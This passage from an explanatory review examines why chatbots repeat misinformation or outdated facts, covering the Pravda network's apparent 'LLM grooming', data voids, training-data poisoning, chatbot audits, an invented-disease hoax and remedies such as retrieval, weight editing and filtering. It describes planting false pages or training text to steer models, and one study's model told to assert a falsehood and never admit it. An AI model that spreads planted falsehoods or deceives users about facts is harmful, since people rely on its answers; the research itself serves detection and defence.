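A study that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 used far less false text. Misinformation in 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who relied on those scores would have had no warning.

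## False claims from chatbots in public use

A researcher who trains a small model chooses its training text and decides whether it can search the web, but outsiders have much less control over the chatbots people use. A chatbot may answer a question about the news from its weights, from a search, or from both. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also use different search tools, according to a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD, 2026).

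Testers audit public chatbots by grading their replies to a fixed list of questions, which shows how often false claims appear but seldom why. In May 2026, Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A reply that lists a withdrawn candidate as still running could come from old training text, an old web page or a guess, and it would count toward the 36% in each case.

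### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

The best-known dispute about causes concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. In February 2025, a nonprofit called the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be targeting AI models instead of human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

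NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to Gizmodo, they debunked the claims in 48.22% of their answers and gave non-responses in 18.22%.

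NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt: one from an innocent user, one from a user who assumes the false claim is true, and one from someone who wants to spread it. Testing ten chatbots with three prompts for each of 15 claims would give 450 answers, and the published percentages fit 151 answers that repeated the false claim, 217 that debunked it and 82 non-responses.

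Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was flooding "search results and web crawlers". Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for both search engines and training text, so this wording covers both routes. Some press accounts mentioned only one, such as Meduza (2025), which reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The audit hadn't tested that. The clearest evidence was for search, since seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles.

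### The case for data voids

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offered a different explanation. On 22 April 2025, the team asked 13 yes-or-no questions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Thirty of those 34 didn't support the claim, though ten of the 30 presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

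The citations depended heavily on the question.

| Kind of question | Number asked | Number that drew a Pravda citation | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and widely debunked | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Narrow, matching a Pravda story | 5 | 3 | 20 |

No chatbot cited the network when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that many news organisations have debunked. When asked whether the Pentagon supervised 13 such laboratories in Armenia, Copilot cited the network in four of eight answers.

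The chatbots cited Pravda where mainstream coverage was thin. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Pravda's text had shaped the models in training, the citations would have been spread across all kinds of questions. Researchers had already described such gaps in coverage, or data voids, in search engines, and chatbots that search have the same problem because they can only use the pages that exist. On this account, users will rarely see the Pravda network's claims unless they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic.

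They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its grading rules, for using some obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for combining answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation in its 33% figure. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an opinion piece, adds that two-thirds of the prompts were written to provoke falsehoods, and that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts with journalists.

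In its FAQ, NewsGuard responds to several of these points without naming a critic. It defends the loaded prompts by saying that some users have an agenda and some want propaganda. It also says it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request. The FAQ doesn't address the complaint about answers that flagged a claim. The loaded prompts are reasonable for measuring what a propagandist could get from a chatbot, but they make 33% a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

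The FAQ also explains why later tests may find fewer falsehoods. Reliable reports about a new false claim take time to appear, and chatbots begin to cite them once they do. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published, and by then NewsGuard's own report may have helped fill some of the gaps in reliable coverage. This explanation is reasonable only if the chatbots were getting their answers from search, because new web pages don't change a model's weights.

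The two sides agree about more than the headlines suggest. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) blames gaps in reliable coverage for many of the failures, as does NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. But the two sides disagree about intent. Sadeghi thinks the network is trying to corrupt AI models, while Alyukov and colleagues note that it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They reason that someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

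### Thirteen questions, asked 32 times each

The smaller audit also has weaknesses, and Alyukov and colleagues call it preliminary. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and a chatbot tends to repeat itself when asked the same question again. Copilot cited the network in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. Of the 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, five produced a Pravda citation, and four of those involved Copilot. The finding that broad questions never led to the network is based on three questions.

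The narrow questions also introduce some circularity. The researchers built them from claims they had found only in Pravda stories, so a chatbot that searched for one of those claims was always likely to find Pravda.

The argument about data voids has a bigger problem. It explains why chatbots cited Pravda links, but only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training text or from guessing.

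Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely because the chatbots didn't make up web addresses and because several chatbots supported the same claims. But the questions were yes-or-no, and two chatbots that are guessing will often agree. Gemini also gave different verdicts on the same question in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. Guessing would produce such variation, but so could changing search results.

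Neither audit can show whether a false claim came from a chatbot's training or from a web search. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user. A link in an answer is good evidence that the chatbot searched, but it may also have searched when it gave no link. The pattern they found could fit both explanations. Planted text should influence training most on obscure topics, where little other text contradicts it, and searches on those topics also find mostly bad pages.

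### Later audits

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points*, an audit that counted sources instead of false claims. Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 replies, 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

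Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. Most of the questions were much broader than NewsGuard's (for example, what the main obstacles to peace were). A reply can also cite a Russian ministry accurately without endorsing it. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders don't have enough data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Reported rates depend heavily on what a study counts. FDD's audit covered state media from countries including Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey, and found what it called state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used a program to sample documented Kremlin propaganda and write the questions. They tested five models and found substantially lower rates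 than the small audits had suggested, especially for questions that resembled ordinary searches for information about Ukraine.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots, all with internet access, debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Under NPR's strict grading, a reply had to begin with an accurate answer, analyse the claim or its source correctly, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one question because it repeated a story that a French magazine had never published, and the reply didn't question it until the sixth paragraph.

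NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, where sometimes the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. So the chatbots did more than repeat what a basic search returned. They may have searched more widely, judged the sources better or used what they had learned in training. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones. Bad search results may have caused the errors, but poor coverage of a topic could also lead to both the bad sources and the wrong answer.

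### Propaganda in training text

The evidence that propaganda gets into training text comes from other methods, such as searching web archives. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the Common Crawl web archive contained 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Few, if any, of the models that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 can have learned much from the Pravda network's English pages through Common Crawl, because the archive had hardly any of them. The models could still have learned the same claims from the Russian state media that the network copies, or from pages that developers collected themselves. Newer models have had far more chance to learn from the network's pages. At least one developer has filtered those pages out, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

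DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It took a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that promoted a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and gave the opening to a version of Llama 3.1 405B that had only been pretrained. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. But the same test failed on a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so models don't necessarily memorise archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda's articles this way, because most of them appeared after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

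A model can recite an article without asserting its claims in conversation. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from six studies that government control of the media already influences what models write, through their training data. According to NPR, models described China's government more favourably when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The studies show that state media can influence a model without anyone planting text for it, but they don't show where a chatbot got a particular false claim.

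### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that, starting in early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

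In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms might be bixonimania.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl's role in training. That explanation is very unlikely for the first answers, which came within about four months of the hoax. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a training cutoff of October 2023. Search is a better explanation, and she mentions that chatbots also take in live information from the internet. Neither magazine reports whether each chatbot had searched before answering.

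Copilot's remark is weak evidence of learned misinformation because it contains nothing specific to the hoax. The chatbot may have gone along with a question about a disease it had no information about, as models often do with invented medicines. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence because it matches the hoax, unless the user had brought it up. The strongest evidence comes from replies in which a user described symptoms and the chatbot supplied the name, because a model wouldn't come up with "bixonimania" by chance. Osmanovic Thunström says this happened only after the chatbot had gone through more likely causes, such as allergies.

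A paper in a peer-reviewed journal later cited the hoax and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The hoax now has a Wikipedia page. Models with later cutoffs may therefore have learned the false claim, that it was a hoax, or both. A chatbot that repeated the claim today could have got it from training or from search.

### Timing as a test

The reasoning about bixonimania works for other claims too. If a claim first appeared on date s and a model's training cutoff is τ, the model cannot have learned the claim in training when

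s > τ.

If a false claim first appeared after a model's training cutoff, a chatbot that repeats it must have found it through search, taken it from the user's question or guessed it. If the claim appeared before the cutoff, the chatbot could also have learned it in training. Comparing the dates can therefore rule out training as the source but can't confirm it.

Russian state media claimed that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who didn't exist, had died in Russia's attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025. Sadeghi writes that the name was previously associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for it would have found little except the false story. Several chatbots had repeated the story by June. A new model takes months to train and release, so search is the most likely source.

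NewsGuard's 33% can't be read this way because it combines old and new claims. The network spread the claims between April 2022 and February 2025, according to the report text in the AI Incident Database, and GPT-4o's cutoff falls in the middle of that period. Separate rates for claims from before and after each model's cutoff would reveal more about the causes.

The claims in NPR's audit were newer, dating from December 2025 to July 2026. One was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled in June. The testers asked about this claim in July, and all the chatbots rejected it. The chatbots are very unlikely to have learned about such a recent attack in training, so they probably found reports of it online.

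A correct answer is weaker evidence of search than a repeated falsehood with unusual details, though, because a model can often reject a new claim on general grounds. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tried to test a model only on events it had no knowledge of. The researchers asked the model about 20 events and dropped the 12 on which it reported reliable knowledge. In the main test, the model judged 240 false claims about the other eight and gave a basis for each verdict. The model's stated basis was general knowledge for 122 claims and recall of specific facts for only one, and it reported no reliable basis for judging 108. These are the model's own reports, and models are often wrong about their own cutoffs, so a tester should also check the dates independently.

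### The same question with search on and off

A paired test could separate the causes that timing leaves open. The tester would ask two versions of a model about the same false claim, one with a cutoff before the claim appeared and one with a cutoff after it. Each version would answer with search off and again with search on. Suppose the answers repeated the claim at these invented rates:

| | Search off | Search on |
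|---|---|---|
| Cutoff before the claim appeared | 4% | 30% |
| Cutoff after the claim appeared | 16% | 33% |

With search off, the older version repeats the claim 4% of the time. It can't have learned the claim or looked it up, so it must be guessing or going along with the question. Turning search on raises the rate by 26 points. With search off, the newer version repeats the claim 12 points more often than the older one, and training may explain that difference.

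But the newer version may also guess more readily. To allow for this, the tester could ask both versions about similar claims that the tester made up and never published. If they accepted 4% and 7% of these with search off, the estimated effect of training would be

(16 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 9 points.

The same design would work for outdated answers. If a chatbot names a team's former coach as the current one only when search is on, it has probably found an old page.

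Companies retire old versions, so a tester has to compare two versions while both are available. Search results change from day to day, so the tester should save the fetched pages and give both versions the same pages. Some apps don't let users turn search on or off, and a version accessed through a developer interface may behave differently from the public product.

No published audit appears to have run all four conditions, but several cover part of the comparison. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* includes a small comparison of model versions. In Britain, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers and Grok-2 in none. However, the researchers chose the versions without regard to when the claims appeared, and each chatbot decided whether to search.

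In NewsGuard's monthly audits, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Sadeghi attributes the change to live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events, sometimes using planted pages. The companies also replaced or updated their models during that year, so search may not be the only reason.

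*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared models with and without web search on about 6,000 political claims. Performance hardly varied with the year of the claim and depended much more on the information the models retrieved. GPT-4o with web search labelled 77% of the claims correctly, and 92% when it also had curated material. Labelling a claim is an easier test than answering a question that assumes it, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot would repeat a false claim in conversation.

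*Friend or Foe?* (2026) comes closer to testing memory alone. It tested four open models, fine-tuned differently from the same base model, on ten Russian wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When the questions were in Russian, the model for Ukrainian speakers resisted the narratives least, while the one for Russian speakers rejected them most strongly. Since the four share a base model, their differences must come from later training, which a paired test would also have to keep constant.

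*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) has the best design for studying false claims that come from search. The researchers wrote 90 harmless false stories, checked that a chatbot's search found little or nothing on each topic, and kept 56. They then published their own pages on those topics and looked for the planted content in the chatbots' answers. Because they had invented the claims and checked for existing information first, they could largely rule out training as the source.

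## Trials of remedies for each cause

A model needs newer information to correct an outdated answer and more reliable information to correct a learned falsehood. Some remedies supply only one of these, and others only make the model more cautious. Most trials count errors without sorting them by cause, so it isn't always clear which kind of error a remedy has fixed.

### Choosing which answers to look up

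Retrieval is the obvious remedy for outdated answers because the model can read a current page without any change to its weights. But searching takes time and money, so a developer may want to search only when the model's own answer is likely to be outdated. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by scoring every test question, looking up the top-scoring 20% in their Wikidata snapshot, and keeping the model's own answers to the rest.

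| Basis for the score | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Entropy of the answer's first word | 45% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |

Picking questions at random would find about 20%. The drift probe, which estimates from hidden states whether a fact has changed, did best. The entropy method had to look up 29% of the questions to reach the same overall accuracy. The formula based on past changes came second and needs no access to hidden states, so an outsider could use it with any chatbot.

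The simulation assumed perfect lookups by giving every question on the list the correct answer from the snapshot that Elbadry and colleagues used for marking. The 63% therefore measures how well the probe chooses questions, not how much a real search would help.

Neither the drift probe nor entropy would flag a popular myth that the model states consistently, so the model would repeat it without searching.

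### When a search finds old pages

Real searches return old pages along with new ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this mix with 10,000 questions about facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024. Every question has a current answer and an outdated one, each supported by a passage. The prompts included the current date, the date of each page's last change, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

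The table compares two sets of three passages, each with one passage that gives the current answer. In the first set, the other two passages are on a similar subject but don't answer the question. In the second set, one of those two gives the outdated answer instead.

| Model | No outdated passage: right | No outdated passage: wrong | One outdated passage: right | One outdated passage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
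| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

(In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.) A single outdated passage more than tripled the share of wrong answers in all three models, even though the prompt also contained the current answer and the passages had dates. The error rate depended heavily on whether a model could tell which passage was current. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it judged both passages correctly, compared with 73% when it misjudged both.

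Sorting the passages by date helped some models and hurt others. Llama 70B's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 79 with the newest passage first and 54 with the oldest first. Qwen's was 7 with the newest first and 52 with the oldest first.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep old pages out of the search results by ranking newer ones higher. This cut the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five results from 88% to 50%. It also cut the share with a page giving the current answer from 87% to 70%, because a page can be months old and still correct. The loss would probably be greater for facts that never change, since the best page about them may be decades old, but HoH has no questions about such facts.

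Preferring new pages can also favour misinformation. In the earlier example, C became the team's coach at the end of June 2023, and the false reports about D followed in July. A search that put the newest pages first would have ranked D above C.

When a search returned an outdated page and no current one, the models often gave a confident wrong answer. They were more likely to admit uncertainty when it returned neither, so a search that finds only an outdated page can be worse than no search. Newer models may handle such cases better. The test's outdated pages were also earlier versions of the same articles, so they looked much more like the current pages than most old web pages would.

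### Answers that a search fixes and spoils

Extra text can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked models about facts in particular years, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. The models answered first from memory and then with text from Wikipedia.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory. With the subject's latest article in the prompt, it kept 76% of those correct answers and corrected 62% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the article fixed about 24 wrong answers and spoiled about 15 correct ones. With only the article's most relevant passages in the prompt, the figures were 29 and 6.

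Özer and Yıldız then had the model turn the article into a list of dated facts about the subject and answer from the entries that matched the question. This hardly changed the results for the 70B model. For Llama 3 8B, which got 43% right from memory, it corrected about 47 answers in 100 and made 3 right answers wrong, compared with 36 and 8 for retrieved passages. A smaller model may have more trouble sorting out the dates on its own.

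*Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with news reports, where the latest development often has fewer articles than earlier developments. Adding a summary of each event's people, places and results raised accuracy on questions about changing events by up to 9.63 points, but the models still struggled to track the current situation.

Search errors reduce the benefit of choosing the right questions to look up. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are outdated and 800 are correct. With a budget to look up 20% of the answers, the drift probe selects 126 outdated answers and 74 correct ones. If the search fixes 80% of the outdated answers and spoils 10% of the correct ones, the net gain is 0.8 × 126 − 0.1 × 74 ≈ 93 correct answers, compared with 126 if every lookup were perfect.

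Retrieval can also correct learned falsehoods if the search finds reliable pages. In the test on political claims described earlier, GPT-4o with web search did better when it also had curated material. In a data void, however, a search may return the false claim itself.

### Medical guidelines, found but not followed

Retrieval should work well for guidelines, since they have official titles and dates. Guan and colleagues gave two models search tools and repeated the TempoMed-Bench questions, which name the guideline and the year. The correct answer was the current recommendation in one version and the older recommendation in the other, where the question gave the earlier guideline's year.

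| Model | Search tool | Current guideline: right | Earlier guideline: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

(GPT-5's 79.7% is higher than the 70.69% in the main test, apparently because this table leaves out invalid replies and "I don't know".)

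Guan and colleagues report changes of −3.15 to +14.14 points with search, with the largest gain on questions about earlier guidelines. For current recommendations, the changes ranged from −3.15 to +5.6 points, and two of the four combinations did worse with search than without it. Search therefore helped the models more with recalling old advice than with giving current advice.

Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the search found the right guideline, but a second tool added web pages that conflicted with it. They think such conflicts are the main reason the gains were small, but don't report how often they occurred.

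*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a revision without having to find it first. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. Each model received the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline in its prompt, then had to give the current advice. GPT-5 graded whether the reply recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

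| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models in the study recognised more revisions than they fully incorporated. Larger models did better overall, but the gap stayed about the same within each model family. With a second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap for Qwen3-4B was nearly the same.

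Outdated knowledge explains only a minority of this gap. Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated advice and 4.5% mixed old and new. Even if no answer had both faults, old advice could explain only about a quarter of the failures. Other common problems included leaving out a condition, such as which patients a treatment suits, or getting the strength of a recommendation wrong. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, which also suggests the model was losing details.

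The omissions can still matter clinically. Two doctors reviewed a sample of 300 answers that Zeng and colleagues had enriched for validation. They judged 61 of the 144 answers that didn't fully incorporate the revision to be clinically incorrect.

Answers were most likely to contain outdated advice when a guideline modified an existing recommendation. Such advice appeared in 10.7% of answers about changes in a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% of answers about entirely new recommendations. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate of outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed, and the instruction did little about missing details, which were a larger problem than outdated advice.

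### Editing the weights

Developers can also change a fact in the model itself. Knowledge editing methods look for the weights linked to a fact and alter them so that the model gives a new answer. A typical edit specifies a subject, a relation and a new object, such as the team, "coach" and C.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far such changes spread. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They edited one version of the model with AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, and trained another on 40,000 invented documents per fact. They then gave the models tasks that depended on a planted fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

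AlphaEdit did poorly across the tests. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the rest. Training on documents worked much better, and the model usually kept its new belief through four rounds of argument with another model. It also kept the belief when warned that it had just been trained on something false.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it makes single-sentence changes, so Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into many separate edits. Replacing one coach with another is simpler, but it should also change the answers to questions about who picks the team and who succeeded B.

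Editing a learned falsehood may also correct only part of it. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, models learned the false number and the false story about arrests separately, so an edit that changed only the number could leave the story in place.

Training on documents is more thorough, but at 40,000 documents per fact, 1,000 changed facts would require 40 million documents. To reduce the training needed, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model once to treat any fact placed in its prompt as established. The result came close to separate training for each fact on some tests and fell short on others, though it improved as they trained on more facts. If the approach works, whoever writes the prompt will have to check every fact, since the model would also treat a false one as established.

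Forcing a new answer on a model may also affect its behaviour on other subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to give false outcomes for 12 recent events that the model had already learned about. They then asked the copies unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise concerning ("misaligned") answers. Copies whose hidden states still favoured the true outcome gave more of these answers. Across the 12 events, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

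One version of the training text came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another described a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. Training on the second version led to fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 events.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that genuine updates could have the same effect, because a true change also contradicts what the model learned. This is plausible but untested, since their true versions only repeated what the model already accepted. Still, the results suggest that training text should explain an update. "B left in June 2023 and C took over" is probably better than a bare statement that C is the coach. It also makes clear that the old answer has expired. The training sentences lacked that information in the experiments where models accepted both the old and new answers.

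### Training on newer text

Developers can also continue training a model on recent text without choosing individual facts to change. The clearest trial is the T5 experiment described earlier. Six months of training on Wikipedia edits taught the model few updates, and retrieved passages helped far more. This suggests that training on an update once or twice may not be enough to replace the old answer. It doesn't show that continued training fails in general, because T5 is small and old, and modern developers use far more text.

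Continued training can also make a model worse at other things, even when every new statement is true. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on true statements about the spleen lowered Qwen3.5 9B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by about 7.8 points. In another of their experiments, versions of Llama and Gemma trained on true statements answered every direct question about capitals correctly but failed most of the decisions that required them to write out a choice between two options.

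These experiments repeated a few facts many times, so they probably exaggerate the harm from a normal update. Developers can reduce such side effects by mixing ordinary text into the training data. Slocum and colleagues added one web document for every invented one, because their models otherwise kept bringing up the planted fact in reply to unrelated questions.

Continued training has mixed results as a remedy for learned misinformation. In the experiments with false capitals, training on true statements corrected the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

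Newer text also contains new falsehoods. A developer who used a recent Common Crawl archive to update a model's knowledge of elections and wars would have to deal with the thousands of Pravda network articles in it.

### Stating the date

Adding a date to a question takes almost no effort and can help when a model has learned both the old and new answers, but not when it never learned the new one. It worked well for questions about Vietnam's new provinces, especially when the date was in the question rather than the system prompt. In HoH, giving dates in the prompt didn't stop models from using outdated passages.

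A harder goal is a model that can answer as of any year. A doctor reviewing a patient's treatment from 2012 needs the 2012 guideline, not the latest one. Guan and colleagues asked models about the same guidelines as of each year from 2000 to 2026. In 22% of cases, GPT-4.1 endorsed the current recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, which is right for a patient today but wrong for the years before the guideline changed. In 53% of cases, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, agreed with both recommendations for every year, so its answers did not depend on the date.

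Training the models further to distrust older sources could weaken their recall of earlier recommendations, which was already much worse than their recall of current ones. It could also damage knowledge that never went out of date, because old textbooks contain far more lasting facts than expired ones.

Including a date doesn't help correct a myth that was always false, but it may help when the consensus has changed. For example, if a user asks what doctors recommended about peanuts in 2005, the old advice is the right answer.

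### Removing falsehoods from training text

The most direct way to stop a model learning a falsehood is to leave it out of the training text. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers first excluded websites on blocklists, including sites that EU countries have banned for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

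Tilde's report is evidence that a developer can filter on this scale. It doesn't show whether the filter made the base model less likely to repeat propaganda, because the model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge.

Sorting by topic also means that deleting a group of documents about war removes independent reporting, history and fact-checks along with the propaganda. The model may then know less about what happened in Ukraine, at least from Russian sources. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text in the collection before the developers repeated some of it. The topic filter also covered only Russian, while the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

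The bushfire experiment provides better evidence that filtering can work. Models trained on neutral text claimed that there had been arson arrests far less often than models trained on the false posts. But the researchers knew which passages were false and removed every one. A real filter has to find them among billions of pages and will miss some copies.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, object that a model trained without a falsehood hasn't learned to reject it. The EchoMist results fit this, since most models did worst on claims from 2025, which rarely if ever appeared in their training data. Filtering a myth out of the training data may stop a model from repeating it unprompted but leave the model more likely to agree with a user who brings it up.

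Filtering can't supply later facts. It can shift the balance between old and new ones, but it also removes a lot of useful information. In the invented document counts for the coaches, B had 1,200 supporting documents and C had 460. Deleting everything from before July 2023 would leave 100 for B and all 460 for C, but it would also delete most of the evidence that B was the coach in 2021, along with everything else on those pages.

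Another option is to keep doubtful text but mark where it came from. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this by training a model on two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The model learned to repeat the source that had more often proved right in training. Similarly, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used random strings as source labels and found that models absorbed new statements more readily when the label had previously come with statements that helped the models answer questions correctly.

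These were small experiments with artificial labels, and they address misinformation better than outdated knowledge. A reliable newspaper's 2022 article naming B was accurate when it came out. A model that had learned to rely on the newspaper would still need the article's date to detect that the answer might be outdated.

### Training on falsehoods labelled as false

Raza and colleagues propose training models on false claims paired with corrections, instead of filtering the claims out, and compare this to vaccination. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, paired each with a fact-checker's correction, and mixed them with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. During fine-tuning, the models learned to reject each claim or give the correction.

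On average, the four small models' TruthfulQA scores rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and their rejection rate on 200 unseen false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. MMLU scores hardly changed at the 5% dose. At 20%, Mistral 7B rejected 85.0% of the claims, up from 79.0%, but its MMLU score was 3.2 points below the original.

A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones. The lower figures outside health suggest that some of the benefit depends on the topic, though Raza and colleagues don't give each topic's rejection rate before training.

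The main weakness is that the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that called every claim false would score 100%. TruthfulQA isn't a good check on this because its true answers begin with a denial four times as often as its false ones. A model that had become more likely to say "no" could therefore improve on both tests. Raza and colleagues mention excessive refusal as a question for later work.

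In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on both false and genuine notices. They wrote 196 false ones, such as bogus payment requests and wrong meeting places, and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. The models had simulated tools for making payments, sending messages and updating a calendar. They rated how credible each notice was before a user asked them to act on it. In one condition, they also received a warning about misinformation.

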